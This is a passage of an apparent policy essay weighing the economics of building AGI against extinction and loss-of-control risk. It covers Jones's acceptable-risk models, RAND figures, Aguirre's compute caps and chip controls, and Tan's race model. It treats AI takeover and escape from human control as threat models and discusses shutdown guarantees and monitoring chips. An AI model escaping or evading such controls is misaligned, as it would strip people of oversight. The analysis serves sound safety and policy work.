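| Military or nuclear error | Very low | Low if people trust its reports | Modest | Remains |
| Linked failures in infrastructure and finance | Low, though shared general models add to the risk | Medium to high | Modest | Remains |
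| Concentration of power | Low for surveillance, high for replacing most staff | Low to high | High for the extreme version | Remains in milder forms |
| Gradual loss of human influence | High across the economy, but not in any one system | Medium to high | Good enough to replace most workers | Remains, but probably slower and less complete |

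## What forgoing AGI would cost, and whether it could be done

Without AGI, a permanent loss of control would be much less likely, but people might miss out on a great deal of wealth. Whether forgoing AGI is worthwhile depends on how much that wealth would improve people's lives, compared with the risk of AGI killing them.

### How much risk the gains could justify

Charles Jones, one of the economists who developed the weak-link models, has a way to compare the two. In *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), he asks when a society should continue developing AI that could make everyone much richer but could also kill everyone. The working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), gives the full calculations.

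The comparison requires a dollar value for life, which economists infer from evidence such as the extra pay people demand for dangerous work. Jones uses about $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, or $250,000 a year. The average American consumes about $40,000 of goods and services a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. We call this ratio v.

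The comparison also requires an assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a number called relative risk aversion. If it is 1, which is the case of logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing approaches an upper limit.

Suppose AGI has a probability p of killing everyone, and otherwise multiplies everyone's consumption by k. Set wellbeing at v today and at zero after death. With logarithmic utility, survivors would have a wellbeing of v + ln k, so the gamble breaks even when

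(1 − p) × (v + ln k) = v

which makes the largest acceptable risk

p = ln k / (v + ln k)

With a relative risk aversion of 2, survivors gain 1 − 1/k instead of ln k, so

p = (1 − 1/k) / (v + 1 − 1/k)

In the RAND comparison described earlier, the economy with autonomous agents was on average 3.55 times as large in 2045 as the one with only tools. Setting k to 3.55 and v to 6 gives 17% with logarithmic utility and 11% with a risk aversion of 2.

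| AGI multiplies consumption by | Largest acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Largest acceptable risk, risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 8% | 6% |
| 3.55 | 17% | 11% |
| 10 | 28% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 14% |

The two columns are close for small gains but diverge as the gains grow. With logarithmic utility, which is a risk aversion of 1, a large enough fortune can justify almost any risk. With a risk aversion of 2, even unlimited wealth can't justify a risk above about 14%, because utility has an upper limit and people who already live fairly well are close to it. Jones finds the logarithmic result unappealing, and much economics research uses risk aversion values above 1.

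The row for 3.55 probably overstates the gain from AGI, since RAND's median growth rates imply a ratio of only about 1.7. The calculation also assumes that consumption rises as fast as GDP and that everyone shares the gain equally.

Halving v to 3 raises the acceptable risks for the 3.55-fold gain to 30% and 19%, while doubling it to 12 cuts them to about 10% and 6%. People also differ in how much they stand to gain, so with a risk aversion of 2, somebody who consumes half the American average should accept a risk of 22%, and somebody who consumes twice the average only 5%. Jones concludes that poor people would be more willing to take the gamble than rich ones. The people who run AI companies are rich, but they expect a much larger share of the gains than most people do.

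In Jones's first example, the danger builds up with use. AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. Continuing makes sense as long as the yearly risk multiplied by v is smaller than the yearly growth. v starts at 6, so society continues at first because 6% is less than 10%, but v rises as people get richer and have more to lose. With logarithmic utility, they should stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times as rich and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start, because the risk multiplied by v is already 12%, which exceeds the 10% growth.

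### Timing, longer lives and future generations

The simple sum treats the new wealth as if it arrived all at once. In Jones's second model the risk comes at the start, when society adopts the AI, but the gains build up over time. AI raises consumption growth from 2% a year to 10%. In the last column, AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
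|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk is less than half the 11% from the simple sum, even though growth is faster than in the RAND simulations. This is mainly because people would eventually become rich without AI, so AI mostly brings their gains forward. Putting RAND's average growth rates of 5.8% and 2% into the same equation gives an acceptable risk of 3.6%.

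Longer lives change the result far more than money does. Extra consumption can raise wellbeing only up to a ceiling, while extra years aren't limited in this way and can be compared directly with the years that extinction would take away. Someone who expects AGI to cure most diseases can therefore justify accepting a much higher risk of extinction than someone who expects it only to make people richer.

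The effect of future generations on the acceptable risk also depends on whether AGI lengthens lives. If it doesn't, giving later generations more weight lowers the acceptable risk, because extinction would take away their lives too. The acceptable risk falls to zero if their lives count fully and the future is endless. But Jones finds that if AGI halves the death rate, giving later generations more weight can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because they would all live longer too.

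He mentions that many people think human extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths. His model leaves this view out, and including it would lower all these limits. The model also equates catastrophe with death. If people survived but permanently lost control over their future, anyone using the formula would first have to decide how bad that life was.

Society could also wait before building AGI. One case of Jones's second model assumes a risk aversion of 2, no gain in life expectancy and a 10% risk if people build AGI now. In that case, building it now gives a total wellbeing about 5% lower than never building it. If ten years of research would cut the risk to 2%, waiting and then building it gives a total about 2% higher than never building it. Even with logarithmic utility, waiting is slightly better than building it immediately. Waiting helps only if the research reduces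 the risk, and some people who could have been cured would die in the meantime.

### Comparing AGI with the right alternative

People who forgo AGI would still have chatbots, driverless lorries, protein predictors and all other AI that falls short of it, so only the gains beyond those can justify AGI's extra risk. The most common mistake in weighing those gains against the risk is to compare AGI with having no AI.

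Suppose AGI would make people 3.68 times as rich as they would be with no AI, which is RAND's average for 2045. The table shows how the largest acceptable risk falls as the alternative to AGI gets better, with v still at 6.

| What people would have without AGI | Logarithmic utility | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No gains from AI | 18% | 11% |
| 3% more consumption, as in RAND's Tool World | 17% | 10% |
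| 50% more consumption | 12% | 6% |
| Twice the consumption | 8% | 3% |

The tools in RAND's Tool World add so little that they hardly change the answer. But specialised machines that freed half of all working hours could eventually double output, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier hospital example. AGI could then justify less than half as much risk with logarithmic utility, and less than a third as much with a risk aversion of 2.

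The same correction applies to medicine. If AGI halved the death rate but tools could achieve half of that reduction, the acceptable risk in Jones's second model would fall from 29% to about 18%.

It applies to the dangers as well, because a world without AGI isn't safe. In the previous section's invented estimates, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if somebody builds AGI and 4% if nobody does. If the alternative is a world with no AI and no danger, AGI looks worthwhile under either assumption about utility, since 10% is below both of the largest acceptable risks, 11% and 18%. If the alternative is a world where tools double consumption and the 4% danger remains, the largest acceptable total risk is 12% with logarithmic utility and 7% with a risk aversion of 2, so the case for AGI depends on which assumption is right.

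### What RAND's figures imply

Sytsma, who made the RAND comparison, asks how much the advantages his model leaves out, such as safety and stability, would have to be worth to make up for forgoing agents. He adds up the output of each simulated economy until 2045, discounting later output at 8% a year, so that $100 of output in 2045 counts as about $21 today.

Somebody who cares little about uncertainty would need those advantages to be worth 2.8 years of current GDP. The figure falls to 1.2 years for somebody very averse to uncertainty, because the agents' advantage comes partly from a few extremely good results, which a cautious person gives less weight to. If the growth gap lasts beyond 2045, the range rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 years.

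Jones's value of $10 million per life can be used to convert these amounts into risks. At that value, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Sytsma puts 1.2 years of American GDP at about $32 trillion, just under 1% of that. So forgoing agents would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of everyone's death by at least about one percentage point. Using 2.8 years raises the threshold to about two points, and 7.7 years to about six. These rough figures fall in much the same range as the lower estimates from Jones's models.

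Sytsma calls the required benefit relatively modest, and says that preventing extinction might plausibly be worth an infinite amount. That goes too far, since an infinite value would justify giving up anything for the smallest reduction in risk. A finite value is enough to support caution, because the calculation already favours agents by assuming that they are safe and replace people perfectly.

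### Why other economists accept almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much lower limits. They ask how much risk of immediate extinction would be acceptable if AI took control of the economy and raised growth from 1.75% a year to 30%. With future wellbeing discounted at 3% a year, the limit is about 45% with logarithmic utility, 0.28% with a risk aversion of 1.5 and roughly 0.001% with a risk aversion of 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but the table's probability of 0.0028 is 0.28%.)

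The gap between 0.001% and Jones's 4.9% comes mostly from the value placed on life. The difference in growth rates is too small to explain it. Growiec and Prettner set wellbeing to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 times a year's consumption, or nearly $2 billion for an average American. Even with a risk aversion of 1.5, it is worth about $17 million. People don't behave as if their lives were worth that much, so Jones's limits are more believable.

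Another of their results shows how strongly discounting affects such calculations. Even if extinction were certain to follow, a society with a risk aversion of 1.5 would accept rapid growth if it had at least 196 years to enjoy it, and a society with logarithmic utility would need only 42 years. Most people would find either bargain repellent, which is a reason not to rely on a discount rate alone to decide what happens to later generations.

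They also argue that the choice will probably fall to a few political leaders and company heads, whose careers suggest that they fear risk much less than most people do. A gamble that looks reasonable to these leaders could be bad for everybody else.

### Aguirre's plan to prevent AGI

People who think AGI adds more than a few percentage points of risk have a reason, based on these calculations, to consider forgoing it. Aguirre has worked out in some detail how governments could do this. He wants to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would allow most systems that lack at least one of the three.

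So a passive system that matched people at most cognitive work could stay legal, although he would want close supervision of any system with two of the three properties. His proposal therefore fits the argument about autonomy from the first section better than the argument about breadth.

Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the chapter that sets out the plan, has four parts.

Developers would report how much computing they use to train and run their largest models, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Reporting would start at 10^25 FLOP in total, or 10^18 FLOP per second when a model is running.

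**Limits on computing.** No more than 10^27 FLOP could go into any model's output, and no system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. A leading AI chip performs very roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, so a single system could run about 100,000 such chips at full speed.

Anyone who built or ran a system with all three properties would face strict liability and would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if they had taken reasonable care. If several companies were involved in one system, each could owe the full amount, and in some cases managers could face criminal charges. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe. Judges could also order a company to stop dangerous work.

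Regulators would set stricter licensing requirements for more capable systems. Developers of minor systems might only have to notify the regulators, while developers of the most powerful systems would have to give numerical guarantees of safety before building them.

Aguirre intends the computing limits mainly to stop superintelligence. He admits that unless they were quite low, they probably wouldn't prevent an AGI powerful enough to cause serious harm, so he relies on liability and licences for that. But liability may not deter a company when the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could launch a system that would earn it $50 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected payment is only $10 billion and it still gains by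 launching. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong tool for preventing public disasters, but proposes it because legislators could introduce it faster than a full system of licences.

He wants companies to build Tool AI instead of AGI. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* describes narrow systems, passive "oracles" that answer questions, and combinations of smaller systems that people can monitor. The maker of a tool that acts on its own would have to state how likely it is to fail and justify the estimate, as makers of other safety-critical equipment do. He hopes mathematical proofs will eventually provide some of these guarantees, for example that a person can always switch the system off. So far, such proofs work only for short programs and simple properties.

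He thinks people would lose "surprisingly little". He argues that medicine doesn't need artificial researchers because it already has human ones who could use powerful tools. He concedes that cures would take longer and calls this a real loss, but he argues that waiting preserves the option of building AGI later, whereas a disaster could end all options. The delay is easier to defend than the claim that little would be lost, because he doesn't estimate how much growth the tools would fail to deliver or how many lives they would fail to save. RAND's figures probably overstate the loss from his plan, though, because he would allow driverless lorries and other machines that replace workers at a single job, which RAND's Tool World leaves out.

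Other campaigns share parts of this aim. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The proposed ban did not cover AGI, so a company could comply and still build a system that matched people at most work. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 and *A Better Path* of May 2026 also favour tools over AGI.

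### Where to draw the line

General-purpose models are already in wide use, so a ban on AGI would have to separate the permitted ones from the forbidden ones. Aguirre's combination of three properties offers a principle for doing this, but no way to measure whether a model meets it. Even a test score can change sharply with the software around a model, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3. A regulator who agreed with Brockman that Astra is AGI would have to restrict a product businesses already depend on, while one who set a higher standard might allow Astra's successors for years.

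Autonomy is the hardest of the three properties to control because customers can add it with a short program, as they could with Scientist AI. Rules would therefore have to cover how people use a model as well as how companies build it. Nobody could reliably enforce such rules if the model were freely available to download.

Limits on computing avoid these arguments because regulators can count operations. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a system can do. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a system that needs 10^29 FLOP today would fit under the 10^27 limit in less than seven years. Keep the Future Human suggests that an international agency could lower the limit as methods improve, or raise it if developers could prove their systems safe. But lowering it would also prohibit some useful systems that were legal before.

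One could reasonably reply that an imperfect line can still be useful. Governments set speed limits even though no exact speed separates safe driving from dangerous driving. A rule that stopped only the largest and most autonomous systems would still reduce the danger if those systems pose most of it. But it would do little about epidemics, cyber attacks or false missile warnings, which systems well below the line could also cause.

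### How to check that everyone complies

Software is easy to copy and hide, but the most advanced AI chips come from a handful of companies. Aguirre wants governments to use this bottleneck. Many phones already contain security hardware that stops them running unapproved operating systems, and similar features could control AI chips in several ways:

- A chip could confirm its location and shut down if somebody moved it to a forbidden country.
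- It could connect only to approved chips, which would limit the size of a cluster.
- It could require a new licence after a set amount of work, so that a regulator could stop it by withholding the licence.
- It could produce a cryptographic record of the program, data and computing behind a trained model.

Aguirre says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version, and that regulators could monitor them without seeing the data or the models. He acknowledges that critics would still worry about privacy and surveillance.

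Breaking the training limit in secret would be difficult with today's chips. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and a developer uses 40% of that capacity, 100,000 chips would take about nine and a half months to reach 10^27 FLOP. They would use about 140 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to conceal. A developer with 10,000 chips would need almost eight years. But chips ten times as fast would cut that to nine and a half months, so the checks would have to cover smaller computer centres as chips improve. The longer governments wait, the more chips without such controls will be in use.

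Keep the Future Human describes the plan as politically feasible and possible with today's technology. The claim about technology seems roughly right for large training projects. Politically, the plan needs at least the United States and China to decide they don't want superintelligence, and then trust each other not to build it.

### Whether rivals would defect

If AGI could kill everyone, one might expect countries to hold back out of self-interest. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they won't once a race is under way. He models two rivals who are each deciding whether to launch AGI first. V is the value of a safe AGI, π the probability that it is safe, D the cost of disaster to each side, and I the cost of launching. If the winner takes everything,

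leader's payoff = πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = −(1 − π)D

Both payoffs include the same expected loss from disaster, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Launching first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the disaster would be. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for cases where a rival launches despite expecting a net loss.

Suppose a safe AGI is worth $5 trillion to the leader, an AGI has a 90% chance of being safe, a disaster would cost each side $100 trillion, and launching costs $1 trillion. The leader expects to lose $6.5 trillion (4.5 − 10 − 1 = −6.5) and the follower $10 trillion. Each side would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if neither launched. Doubling the cost of disaster makes both results $10 trillion worse, so leading is still $3.5 trillion better than following.

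The comparison assumes that the rival will launch if you don't. If both sides hold back, each gets zero, which is better than losing $6.5 trillion. So a country should wait if it trusts its rival to wait, and hurry if it expects its rival to launch. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modeled the choice before a race begins and also found that mutual restraint can be stable once the danger outweighs the advantage of being first, because neither side gains by breaking it.

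Whether restraint lasts therefore depends on how valuable and how dangerous each side believes AGI would be. In the example, restraint is stable only if a safe AGI is worth less than about $12 trillion. At $20 trillion, the leader expects to gain $7 trillion, so either side would be tempted to break an agreement even if it trusted the other. Optimism about safety creates the same temptation. A government that puts the probability of safety at 99% would expect to gain almost $3 trillion even if a safe AGI were worth only $5 trillion.

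Developers often believe they are more careful than their rivals, and this makes the race worse. If a company gives its own system a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's an 80% chance, going first is worth an extra $10 trillion to it by Tan's formula, because it thinks it is keeping a more dangerous system from coming first. The more the company fears disaster, the stronger this reason to hurry. Tan notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have each justified competing in similar terms.

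Part of this argument depends on the winner taking everything. That may fit a military breakthrough, but commercial AI companies have often caught up with each other within months. If the follower could expect 45% of the prize instead of nothing, a safe AGI would have to be worth about $11 trillion, rather than about $1.1 trillion, before rivals started to race. Tan therefore proposes agreements to share the winnings. He also suggests that developers deposit money before a launch and lose it if they proceed without an independent safety certificate. For full protection, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to one side, or $200 trillion in the example. Nobody could pay that, as he admits, but a smaller deposit would still help a little.

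Inspections would help while both sides were far from AGI, because each could see that it had time to be careful. Tan thinks inspections could make things worse once either side was close, because a country that learned its rival was about to succeed might panic and launch an unsafe system of its own. This is a good reason to start limiting computing long before anyone is close, and to promise the slower side a share of the benefits.

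Aguirre argues that the prize in the race to AGI is an illusion, because AGI would take power away from whoever built it. Governments that believed this would value V much less, and restraint would be in their own interest. He may well be right about an AGI that nobody can control. But a government that agrees with him could still worry that its rival doesn't.

### Where companies and governments stand

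AI companies now speak more openly about slowing down, but none of their main commitments would stop AGI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Yet in February, as Tan's model predicts, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

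Tan also predicts that a limited disaster won't slow the race. OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face is slight evidence against this. The company paused some of its training for two weeks without waiting for its rivals to do so, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But a two-week pause is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up AGI.

The American government has preferred voluntary measures. In late September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The same month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. Neither agreement limits computing or forbids AGI. The channel could still help with a later treaty,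 since countries that can't tell each other about accidents are unlikely to trust each other's promises not to build AGI.
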